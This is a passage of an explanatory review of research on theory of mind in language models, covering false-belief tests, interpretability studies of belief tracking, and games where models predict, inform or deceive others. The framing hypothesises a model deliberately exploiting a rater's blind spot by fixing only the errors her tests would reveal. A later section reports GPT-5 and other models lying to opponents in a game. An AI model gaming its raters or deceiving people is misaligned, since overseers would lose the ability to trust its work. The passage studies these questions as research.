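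The zeros in the last two columns look like the old failure. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the right answer depends on picturing the scene, which is easy for people but hard for a model that works through text.

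But their stories don't mention Adu looking around. He enters the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away, so a reader could fairly take the question to be about where he expects the flower as he walks in. In Ullman's version of this change, John does look around the room, and Ullman reported that GPT-3.5 also failed with transparent containers when John looked around carefully. The zeros are therefore weaker evidence against the newer models than Ullman's results were against GPT-3.5.

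De Haan and colleagues also reprint results that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025, on a reworded version of ToMi with both false-belief and true-belief questions. With low reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini answered 62.5 percent of the false-belief questions and 65.5 percent of the true-belief questions correctly. With high reasoning effort, it answered 99.5 percent of the false-belief questions correctly, but only 28.5 percent of the true-belief questions. Its average was 64 percent at both settings.

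On false-belief stories alone, o3-mini would have appeared to go from mediocre to nearly perfect. Its results on the true-belief stories suggest that longer reasoning made it more inclined to treat any character as mistaken. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar shift in their open models. The shift isn't inevitable, since OpenAI's o1 improved on true beliefs from 37 to 49 percent as its reasoning effort rose, and stayed above 95 percent on false ones.

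Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step has mixed effects too. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-4's accuracy on ToMi from 70 to 73 percent but lowered it from 79 to 72 percent on SocialIQa, a set of questions about people's motives and reactions.

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, studied this more systematically, with 1,088 questions based on seven scenarios and ten kinds of change, five from Ullman and five new. In one of the new changes, Esther shakes a gift box and can tell that it holds either chocolate truffles or licorice. Her parents know that truffles are the only sweets she likes, and their card says they are sure she will like the present. She should therefore expect truffles, although the box contains licorice. Some versions also swapped the correct answers, so a model couldn't succeed by favoring one object.

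All six models did much worse on the changed stories than on the standard ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy overall but lowered it for some kinds of change. Nickel and colleagues tested open models from 2023 and 2024 with 33 to 132 billion parameters. They left out models trained to reason because they couldn't control the form of the reasoning. The findings therefore don't carry over directly to models like GPT-5.

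Their method also exposes some lucky answers, because the model must write down what the character believes after each sentence. For example, a story might say that a closed bag contains sweets, and then that a character reads its label, which says "vegetables". A model might write "sweets" after the first sentence and "vegetables" after the second. Its final answer is right, but its first entry should have been "unknown", because only the reader knew what was in the bag. Nickel and colleagues report that, across the six models, the gains from step-by-step reasoning mostly came with correct steps.

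### The same problem in another setting

Ullman's changes make the old answer wrong, whereas *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) keeps the logic of a problem the same and changes its setting. In the first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o is told what is in them, what Jason believes is in them and which fruits he likes, and must predict which container he will open.

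Muchovej and colleagues ran all 243 combinations and compared the answers with those of a simple program that predicts what people would say by combining a person's beliefs, desires and effort. GPT-4o agreed with this program more than with versions that left out one or more of these factors. The test was easy because the program chose the box 85 percent of the time, but always choosing the box matched GPT-4o's answers less well than the program did.

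The second setting is a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. Genres replace fruits and waiting replaces walking, so every combination in one setting has a counterpart in the other. GPT-4o's predictions still agreed most with the full program, though less than in the first setting. But its predictions for matching combinations in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.48.

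They then reversed the task, giving GPT-4o Jason's action and asking what he believed or wanted. Its answers about beliefs correlated fairly well between the settings (0.78), but its answers about desires hardly did (0.18). A model that infers from Jason's choice that he likes oranges should also predict that choice when told that he likes oranges, but GPT-4o often failed this kind of check, even within one setting.

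The check matters because Muchovej and colleagues take the word "theory" in "theory of mind" literally, as a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions. Such a model should work in any setting, and it should both predict what people will do and explain what they have done. A collection of separate habits might get many predictions right without meeting either requirement. This standard is in one way more generous than the usual tests, because a language model could meet it with a theory of people quite unlike ours, as long as the theory was consistent.

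The evidence is limited to an old model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to do about as badly, but they didn't test any. They also collected no human answers, so we don't know how closely people's predictions would match across the two settings. For example, someone who would cross a room for an orange might not wait an hour and a half for a film. GPT-4o did best on beliefs, which matter most for false-belief tasks.

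### Same answers or same method?

Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to what researchers mean when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. They may mean that its answers match people's, that it reaches those answers by the same computation people use, or, most strongly, that this computation is a causal model of minds like the one Muchovej and colleagues look for. Kosinski's results support the weakest of these claims and Ullman's changes targeted the stronger ones, so both sets of results can be right.

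To illustrate the difference, Hu and colleagues imagine a robot taking the mirror test, in which an animal or child that touches a red mark on its forehead is thought to recognize its reflection. An engineer could program the robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognizes itself, or that the test is useless for children. Ullman had made the same point in 2023 against Kosinski's argument that either the models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it. He argued that a test can be good evidence about children because we already know a lot about how they learn and think.

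Other researchers use a behavioral definition. De Haan and colleagues consider acting as if one had a skill equivalent to having it. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) want tests of whether a model adapts its own behavior to others, as well as whether it predicts theirs.

Experiments can test several parts of the dispute, including whether a model still answers correctly when the bag is transparent, how often people do, and whether the model's mistakes match a particular shortcut. In 2023, GPT-4 often answered as if the story were the standard version, even when its facts had been changed. Reasoning models no longer make many of those mistakes, but experiments haven't yet shown whether the rest come from the models or from ambiguous stories. Right answers alone can't show whether a model keeps a separate record of a character's belief, so researchers have looked inside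 the models.

Other parts of the disagreement are about definitions. Pi and colleagues count the step from seeing a bag's contents to recognizing them as part of theory of mind, while Hu and colleagues treat knowing what "transparent" implies as a separate skill that a test should try not to measure. They could agree on every result and still disagree about what to call it. How many failures are too many is also a matter of definition. Shapira and colleagues hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. Applied to people, that rule would also exclude anyone who gets the transparent bag wrong.

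## What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief?

A language model represents each token, or piece of text, as a list of numbers. It updates these lists in steps called layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's list. If a model keeps a record of what a character believes, the record must be in these numbers.

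One way to look for a tracked belief inside a model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a single piece of information from the model's internal numbers. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter models. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and doesn't in another. The model read the story followed by a statement, such as "the pitcher contains oat milk." The researchers trained probes on each attention head to tell whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

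In Mistral-7B, probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate.

The model might hold this information without using it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues shifted the activity of the most informative heads in the direction that the probes linked to a false statement that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy rose from 33 to 66 percent on false-belief questions and fell from 95 to 85 percent on true-belief questions. Random shifts had almost no effect. A gain on false beliefs can mean that the model now treats everyone as mistaken, so a better measure is how often it gets both versions of a story right. That share rose from 31 to 58 percent in Mistral, but only from 37 to 38 percent in DeepSeek-7B. The shift made Mistral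 better at telling the two versions apart, but mostly changed DeepSeek's bias.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues extended this work to more models and found that larger and instruction-tuned ones represent beliefs more reliably.

### Copying part of one run into another

To study how a model gets from the story to its answer, which probes don't show, researchers use interchange interventions. They run the model on a text and on a variant of it, then rerun the original with one part of the model's internal state replaced by the same part from the variant run, and let the rest of the computation follow from there. They use a hypothesis about what that part contains to predict the model's new answer, then repeat the swap with many pairs of texts and count how often the prediction is right. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods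 for studying the insides of models, calls causal interventions like these the gold standard for finding where a behavior comes from, though they take a lot of computation.

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a story about David and Carla, then asks what Bob believes a bottle contains. The right answer is "unknown", because Bob isn't in the story. In a variant, Bob takes David's place and fills the bottle with beer. When the researchers copied the activations at Bob's name from the variant run into the original run, the model answered "beer". So at that point, the activations at the name include something that connects Bob to the bottle.

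### Bob's beer and Carla's coffee

Prakash and colleagues then used stories to work out the steps in between. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither can see what the other does, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee and has no belief about what is in the bottle.

They first tested 15 models on such stories. Only three, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, were right more than 80 percent of the time both with and without sentences about who could see whom. Each experiment on these models used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

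According to the researchers, the model labels each person, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is person 1, the bottle is container 1 and beer is drink 1, while Carla, the cup and coffee are person 2, container 2 and drink 2. The model then answers a question about Carla and the cup in two steps.

The binding lookback finds the right drink's label. While reading the story, the model stores the labels "person 1, container 1" at the word "beer" and "person 2, container 2" at the word "coffee". When it reaches the question, it brings the labels for Carla and the cup to the final token. Attention heads there match them with the labels stored at "coffee" and copy back the label "drink 2", but not yet the word itself.

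In the answer lookback, attention heads use the label "drink 2" as a pointer to find the word it refers to in the story, "coffee", and copy that word to the final token.

Prakash and colleagues suggest that it helps to store information with labels the model can look up later, because the model reads the story before it sees the question.

Their most informative experiment tests whether the final token holds a label before it holds a word. It uses a variant of the original story, with the same people and containers in the opposite order and new drinks. Carla first fills her cup with tea, and then Bob fills his bottle. The question is again what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answer is coffee in the original, where it is drink 2, and tea in the variant, where it is drink 1.

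Suppose the researchers copy the final token's numbers from the variant run into the original run. If the numbers contain the word, the model should answer "tea". If they contain only the label "drink 1", the model should look up drink 1 in the original story and answer "beer". That would be strange, because beer is the wrong answer to both stories and doesn't appear in the variant.

Llama-3-70B answered "beer" when the researchers copied the numbers at any layer from 34 to 52. When they copied them after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. So the model replaces the label with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

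The researchers tested the earlier steps in the same way. The table shows where each swap changed Llama-3-70B's answer.

| Part copied from the variant run | Layers | New answer | What the part contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names and containers in the story, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | The other drink in the original story | Order labels for people and containers |
| The drinks, from a variant with the two sentences in reverse order | 33–38 | The other drink in the original story | Each drink's own label and those of its person and container |
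| The final token | 34–52 | The other drink in the original story | The label of the right drink |
| The final token | After 56 | The variant's drink | The drink itself |

As a check on the result in the first row, the researchers also copied the names and containers without holding the drinks fixed, and the answer usually stayed the same. The hypothesis predicts this too, because the labels at the drinks and the labels from the question then change together and still match.

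The other two models showed the same pattern, which would be hard to produce by repeating the last drink mentioned or recalling a familiar plot. This is good evidence that, on these stories, the models don't rely on the shortcuts that worry critics of the behavioral tests.

### When one character can see the other

The stories so far test only whether a model keeps each person's actions separate. A longer version adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee, but Carla still shouldn't know what is in the bottle.

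Prakash and colleagues propose that the model uses a visibility lookback to track what one character learns by observing another. When a sentence says who can see whom, the model forms a label for that relationship and carries a copy forward to the question. Matching the copy to the original lets the model retrieve information about the person observed and add it to what the observer knows.

To test this, the researchers used pairs of stories that differ in whether one character can see the other, and copied the model's internal numbers between the paired stories. Copying the numbers at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink at layers 10 to 23. Copying those at the question and the answer did so only after layer 31. At the layers in between, neither swap worked alone, but both together did. This fits the proposed lookback, since replacing only one copy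 of the label leaves a mismatch. The researchers are less sure what the model fetches, but their best guess is the order label of the observed character.

If this account is right, the model stores who did what and who could see whom, and works out Bob's belief only when asked about him. For these stories, this gives the same answers as belief tracking in the strict sense. But the method could fail when a belief depends on a long chain of events that the model must put together all at once.

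The experiment also helped the models considerably by instructing them to track each character's beliefs and stating that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing the action. The results show how a model applies this rule but not whether it would do so without the instruction. The stories are also simpler than the classic test. Each person fills one container and nobody changes it afterwards, so no character holds a false belief. Characters either know what is in a container or have no idea, a distinction that chimpanzees can also make.

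To cover false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues ran some of the same experiments on BigToM, the collection that includes the story about Noor. In Llama-3-70B, the final token held a label at layers 33 to 51 and the word after layer 59, much as before. Swapping the part of the story that says whether Noor saw the milk change also switched the answer. But the label and the word were in different directions in the model's numbers than in the restaurant stories. The model seems to follow similar steps for both sets of stories but encode the information differently. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories are too varied for the full set of swaps.

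All three models handled stories with three people, three containers and three drinks when nobody could see anyone else, but none did so reliably once the stories specified who could see whom.

### Anna's cup

A model that tracks false beliefs also has to keep a character's belief separate from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where this happens. A typical text in their study is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red".

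Anna's belief here is an asserted belief, because the text states it. A derived belief is one the reader must work out from what the person could see. In another of their texts, Anna paints the cup blue and Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. Carol should think the cup is blue, though the text doesn't state this.

Steele and colleagues first checked that models treat the two kinds of belief differently. When they changed the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99 percent of 200 cases, and two other models did so about as often. Adding a sentence about what a character saw almost never changed the answer about an asserted belief. The texts for derived beliefs always included two colors in random order, so a model couldn't succeed by copying the only color or the last one. The texts also contained no rule about how people form beliefs,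 so the result is stronger evidence than the restaurant stories that the models apply such a rule themselves.

Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed this test without examples, mostly because they favored the last color or answered unreliably. Three 7-billion-parameter models from different families passed it regardless of order. The smaller models' failure was partly due to prompting. With four worked examples, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 87 percent on the visibility task, regardless of order, but it still couldn't distinguish a stated belief from a stated fact.

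For the swaps, the researchers copied only a subspace, a small set of directions in the model's activations. An algorithm searched for the eight directions that best changed the answer when their values were copied from another text. For example, copying the values from a text in which Anna believes the cup is red made the model say "red" instead of "blue".

They then tested whether directions found with one kind of belief also worked on the other. In the base models, which have had no instruction tuning, directions found with asserted beliefs changed answers about derived beliefs, and vice versa, at 74 to 97 percent of the strength they had on their own kind. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model, directions found with asserted beliefs had only 47 percent of their strength on derived beliefs, but directions found with derived beliefs kept 89 percent on asserted ones. The researchers conclude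 that the model puts both kinds of belief in the same place, which they call a value slot.

The slot contains a color but doesn't mark whether that color is Anna's belief or the fact. Directions found with questions about what Anna thinks also changed answers about the real color, with 89 to 95 percent of their original strength in Qwen and Mistral models and 87 percent in OLMo 2.

### How the model chooses between belief and fact

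If the slot doesn't distinguish the belief from the fact, something else must. Steele and colleagues found a mechanism at the end of the question that selects which of the two the model reports, and they call it a router.

When completing "The cup is", the model usually says "red", the real color, though Anna believes the cup is blue. The researchers copied in a small part of the model's state from another text about someone's belief, with a different object and color, such as one in which Dan believes a box is green. If the copied part contains a color, the model should now say "green". If it determines whose view the model reports, the model should say "blue". As in the experiment with Bob and Carla, neither text would suggest this answer on its own.

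The model said "blue" in every case, never "green". A swap in the other direction, from a text about reality, made the model give the true color instead of Anna's. Belief and reality also have separate routers. Using the router for one on a question that needed the other had at most 28 percent of the normal effect.

A search for directions that change an answer when swapped may find some that the model doesn't normally use. So the researchers also removed the routers from ordinary runs, without copying in anything. In OLMo 2, removing the belief router cut correct answers about beliefs from 96 percent to zero, and removing the reality router cut correct answers about the facts from 100 percent to 2 percent. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed similar drops from a lower starting score. Removing the same number of random directions made little difference. This is good evidence that these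 two models use the routers. The removal test didn't cover the value slot, so the evidence that the models use it is weaker.

In another check, a probe on a Qwen model could tell perfectly whether a color word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The model held this information next to the color, but the directions that controlled its answer didn't depend on it. Probes alone could easily have led researchers to conclude that the model marks colors as beliefs and uses that mark to answer.

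The router experiments used short sentences about a few colors, and the text always stated both the belief and the fact. A model could therefore pass by matching a question about someone's opinion to the sentence that reports it, without inferring anything from what the person saw. The router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it isn't tied to one verb. But the experiments don't show that the model uses the same router to choose between the facts and a belief it has to infer.

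Steele and colleagues also looked briefly at second-order beliefs. For example, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model must say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B was right 9 percent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 94 percent. But base models were almost perfect when the prompt led them through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, so they could already combine the steps. Second-order beliefs used the same value slot as first-order ones in one model, and a separate router in another.

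*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, reports that the slot and a shared router also handle statements about fiction, other times and things that might have been. The machinery may therefore be a general way to keep separate what holds in different contexts, including a person's beliefs. Whether that counts as theory of mind depends on whether the term requires a mechanism used only for reasoning about minds, but the answer doesn't affect whether the model can keep a false belief separate from the truth.

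### Belief heads and sensitive parameters

Two other studies searched for small parts of a model that matter especially for questions about beliefs. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to run the research, including choosing the hypotheses and experiments. The agents studied Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. In one prompt, James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. The final was in New Jersey, which the model had to recall from its training. The prompt then asks where James thinks the final is or where it really is.

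Switching off one attention head in layer 4 cut accuracy on questions about what people think from 86 to 34 percent and left accuracy on questions about the facts at 71 percent. Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78 to 21 percent and raised accuracy on what people think to 100 percent. Wang and colleagues call these heads "belief heads" and report similar ones in other models.

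But the heads may have a simpler job. The prompt names only Los Angeles, so a model can answer the question about James by copying the one place in the text. The layer-4 head could do this copying, and the other three could favor remembered facts over the text. The increase to 100 percent fits this reading, because turning off those three heads would leave nothing to compete with copying. This shortcut can raise scores substantially. In the study by Steele and colleagues, one of the 3-billion-parameter models scored 94 percent on second-order beliefs when the text named one color, and 28 percent when it named two.

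Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, estimated how much a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect its answers to theory-of-mind questions. They left out the parameters that mattered most for language in general, then overwrote the most sensitive of the rest, about 0.001 percent of all parameters, with an average value. Llama-3-8B's average score on Kosinski's tasks, which include true-belief controls, fell from 62 to 49 percent. Overwriting random parameters had no such effect.

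Besides impairing theory of mind, the procedure made the models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most scored lower on a broad test of knowledge and understanding. Wu and colleagues trace this damage to the way most current models encode the position of each word. The same procedure caused no drop in Jamba, which doesn't encode positions this way. The researchers tried a range of settings for each model and reported the one that did the most harm, which makes the effect look larger.

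Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology article that the results suggest models use patterns for tracking word positions to form internal beliefs. This is plausible, since a model that loses track of who came first in a story would have trouble with labels such as "person 1". But a model that can't repeat a passage will fail many tests, so the study doesn't show that these parameters have a special role in reasoning about beliefs.

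### From characters to readers

All of these experiments are about people in a story, and the text states either what they believe or what they saw. A rater is usually outside the text. The nearest equivalent for the leap-year program would be a story in which a woman runs it on three pairs of dates and approves it without reading the code. A model with a visibility lookback could use those details to work out what she missed.

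A real request might say only "write a program that counts the days between two dates". It doesn't mention what the rater will check, so a visibility lookback has nothing to look back to. The model would need to get this information from somewhere else, such as its training on other raters' verdicts. The experiments also ask directly what someone believes, and on the account by Prakash and colleagues, that question triggers the search for the answer. A model writing a program isn't asked what the rater knows.

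## Do models act on what others know, or only report it?

The rater who approved the leap-year program doesn't know that it gets leap years wrong. A model might correctly say so if asked, yet write the same program for her as for a rater who checks everything. To exploit her blind spot deliberately, it would have to use what it knows about her, unprompted, when it chooses what to write, perhaps by fixing only the errors that the dates she tests would reveal.

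In most false-belief tests, the model only has to report what someone believes. Some newer tests also measure whether it uses that answer to predict what the person will do or to choose its own action.

### Moldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must judge whether Mary is likely to know about the mold and predict whether she will pay for the chips or report them. After being told that she paid, it must judge whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model must infer that Mary can't see into the can.

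Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 percent. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the 21 models.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
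| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

All six models almost always recognized that the character didn't know, but they often failed to work out what followed from that. GPT-4o called sensible behavior unreasonable about 85 percent of the time, probably because it judged Mary by its own knowledge of the chips. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings of the last question on three models, and none scored above 30 percent. People who answered questions about 50 of the stories did well on all three kinds of question.

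Step-by-step reasoning doesn't help if the model ignores what the character knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbor sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbor would care most about safety, so he would keep away and call animal control. A model that made this mistake about the rater would predict that she would reject the leap-year program because it is wrong, so it would have no reason to hide the error where she doesn't look.

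The researchers then changed the prompts to see what would close the gap. These are the scores for two of the models, with behavior first and judgment second.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 / 15.3 | 67.0 / 24.9 |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8 / 39.2 | 77.2 / 39.4 |
| Includes the model's own answer about what the character knows | 82.8 / 42.2 | 96.9 / 84.1 |
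| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 / 86.7 | 92.7 / 77.8 |
| The last two together | 93.5 / 94.7 | 96.9 / 96.5 |

The third row is the most informative because the reminder repeats what the model had already said and adds only a cue that the character's knowledge matters. That cue was enough to raise Claude's judgment score by 59 points. These models had the information and could use it, but often didn't unless the prompt pointed them to it.

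These gains are hard to interpret because the main character in every story is unaware of the key fact. A prompt that makes a model more inclined to treat everyone as ignorant will raise its score whether or not it reasons better. True-belief stories would expose this bias, as they did with o3-mini, but SimpleToM has none.

### Predicting a partner and playing against one

In SimpleToM, the model predicts and judges what others do, but takes no action that depends on their behavior. Riemer and colleagues call predicting others "literal theory of mind" and adapting to them "functional theory of mind". They tested both with repeated games.

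In their simplest game, a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the model should soon learn to play paper every time. The researchers measured how far it fell short by its average regret:

regret per round = (best possible score − actual score) / number of rounds

Choosing moves at random would give a regret of about 1. The last column of the table shows the regret a model would have if it always played the winning reply to its own prediction.

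| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Actual regret | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |

Llama-2 predicted its partner's move 92% of the time but played little better than at random. The small reasoning model, trained on the outputs of the full DeepSeek-R1, played almost perfectly but predicted its partner poorly when asked. A test of prediction alone would have ranked Llama-2 higher, even though it played worse. The reasoning model did much worse against a partner who copied earlier moves, with a regret of 0.906 in the same game.

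Part of the problem has nothing to do with understanding other minds. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B its partner's next move, it only needed to know that paper beats rock to win, yet its regret was still 0.238, well above the simple program's. They suspect that these models struggle to reason over a long record of past rounds. The researchers tested only open models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, and the results for the reasoning model suggest that this failure was already disappearing.

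### Ask, tell or pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a game in which the right move depends on who knows what. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. The players enter and leave a room with a bag, a box and a basket, where they put objects in the containers and move them. Anyone in the room sees everything that happens, and anyone outside sees only who enters or leaves.

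At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can ask someone what is in a container, tell someone what is in one, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, and passing loses nothing, so telling a teammate something they already know wastes half a point. The game has four conditions.

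| Condition | When to pass | When to spend half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | The model saw what ended up in the container | The model left while others stayed, so it should ask B |
| Teammate Knowledge | B was in the room and saw what ended up in the container | The contents changed while B was out, so the model should tell B |
| True vs False Belief | B left but is still right | B left and is now wrong, so the model should tell B |
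| Teammate vs Opponent | An opponent will answer (a lie may also count as right) | The model or B will answer and lacks information the other has |

Always making the same choice would score 50 percent. Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, the newest from the GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 series, along with ten people recruited through online groups on AI alignment. The people did well in all four conditions. They are too few and too unusual to represent people in general, and Ackerman uses their results only to show that the rules are clear and the task is possible.

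Ackerman reports that among models that had to reply with just their move, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent matched people at modeling others. The detailed results are more mixed. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 90 percent of the time in Teammate Knowledge, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 98 percent there but only 60 percent in True vs False Belief.

A simple rule of telling B the answer whenever B has left the room would produce Opus's pattern of results. The rule gets Teammate Knowledge right, where B is always wrong after leaving, but only half of True vs False Belief, where B is sometimes out of the room and still correct. In one such case, B saw an orange go into the bag and then left, and nobody touched the bag afterward. Opus gave up half a point to tell B about the orange. When it could reason first, it noticed that B had seen the orange,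 so it passed. GPT-5.2 scored 98 percent in both conditions without written reasoning, so some models don't depend on this shortcut.

No model that had to answer immediately did much better than chance at recognizing when it didn't know something. For example, C puts an apple in the box, and the model leaves the room and will later have to say what is in the box. B, C and D are still in the room and could have moved the apple, so the model should ask B. GPT-5 passed instead of asking when it had to answer immediately, but asked B when it could reason first. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes passed even after long reasoning, because it assumed that nothing had happened after it left unless the story mentioned it.

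When models reasoned in writing, the best ones were nearly perfect in all four conditions, and even older ones did well at modeling others. Reasoning helped most when the model should have kept quiet, because models that didn't reason in writing tended to share information with whoever was about to answer, including opponents.

### Are the models tracking what people know?

Ackerman tested this by making the stories harder, either with more events but no more changes in what anyone knew or believed, or with more of those changes in the same number of events. For example, if B leaves after seeing a ball in the bag, and C then takes the ball out and later puts it back, B's belief goes from true to false and back to true.

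Among models that had to answer immediately, extra events made little consistent difference, but extra changes to B's belief lowered the scores of models that had been doing well. We would expect this if a model updates a record of B's belief each time it changes, because more updates mean more chances for a mistake. A model that was just confused by long stories should have done worse with the extra events too. But shortcuts that work on simpler stories may also fail on stories with more changes, so the result is only suggestive evidence of tracking.

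Two further experiments distinguish knowing what others know from using that knowledge. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and kept the rest of the game the same. The table gives average scores for seven of the more capable models, which again answered without written reasoning.

| Condition | Story | List of what each player knows |
|---|---|---|
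| Self Knowledge | 53.2% | 91.9% |
| Teammate Knowledge | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| True vs False Belief | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Teammate vs Opponent | 60.9% | 76.6% |

These models could mostly choose the right move once they had the list, so the rules of the game weren't the main obstacle. The list didn't consistently help six of the seven weakest models that Ackerman gave it to. Those six had difficulty with the step of turning knowledge about others into a move.

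In the other experiment, Ackerman kept the stories but asked six of the seven capable models about them directly. When B had a false belief, the models correctly said what B believed 99.7 percent of the time. They were also right 95 percent of the time about whether B knew the contents for certain. But when they had to act on B's beliefs, they often told B things B already believed. The comparison isn't exact, because the question about what B believed covered only false beliefs, and the models' wrong moves came mostly when B was right. Even so, their answers would have given a misleading picture of how well they'd play.

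### Lying to an opponent

The rules allow players to lie, and lying is useful only if the opponent is about to answer correctly. In one story, the model puts an apple in the bag, and B and then C leave the room. The model and D then move a brick between the other containers. C will have to say what is in the bag, and will probably say "apple" after seeing it go in.

GPT-5's chat version passed its turn when it had to move immediately. When it reasoned step by step, it worked out that C had left after the apple went into the bag and would answer correctly, so it decided to tell C that the bag held a brick.

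Lying was better than passing only if C was more likely than not to believe the lie. If the model passes, the opponents gain a point. If it lies, its own team loses half a point, and the opponents still gain theirs unless C believes the lie. The average loss relative to the opponents is therefore 0.5 + (1 − p) for lying, where p is the probability that C believes the lie, and 1 for passing. GPT-5 noted that the plan depended on C believing the lie but didn't consider how likely that was. C had reason to doubt an opponent but couldn't rule out the brick, since others had stayed in the room.

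Models that could reason lied to opponents more often than models that couldn't, and they were much better at choosing when to do so. Ackerman's measure of strategic deception gives credit for lying to an opponent who is right and for passing when the opponent is already wrong. Without written reasoning, the seven capable models averaged only 15 percent on it, and 29 percent when they were given a list of what each player knew. So besides knowing what an opponent believed, the models had to see that changing the belief would help them. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lied less than their predecessors, which Ackerman thinks may come from training in good character.

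Of these tests, this one comes closest to deliberately exploiting a rater, because the model picks a false statement based on what the other person has and hasn't seen. But the game makes C an opponent, permits lying and describes who was in the room, and a request to write a program normally does none of these things.

### Finding out what someone knows

A model may have to find out what someone knows before it can use that knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, each of which affects three things the target may care about. In an example from a later version of the game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target prefers C. The target likes fast AI development, safety and public trust. It will switch to A if it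 learns that A speeds up development and C reduces safety. But if it also learns that B increases both speed and trust, it will choose B.

Of the nine facts about the proposals, the target already knows five. Two of the others win the game for the persuader, and the last two spoil it. If the persuader reveals six facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is

(7/9)^6 × [1 − 2(6/7)^6 + (5/7)^6] ≈ 0.075

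The first factor is the chance of never revealing a spoiling fact, and the part in brackets is the chance of then revealing both winning facts.

The target is a simple program that answers questions honestly but volunteers nothing. The persuader can see the target's knowledge and preferences in the "revealed" version of the game but has to ask about them in the "hidden" version. The 124 human participants won 22 percent of revealed games and 29 percent of hidden ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of revealed games, but its win rate in hidden games was 11 points below the human rate and not reliably better than chance.

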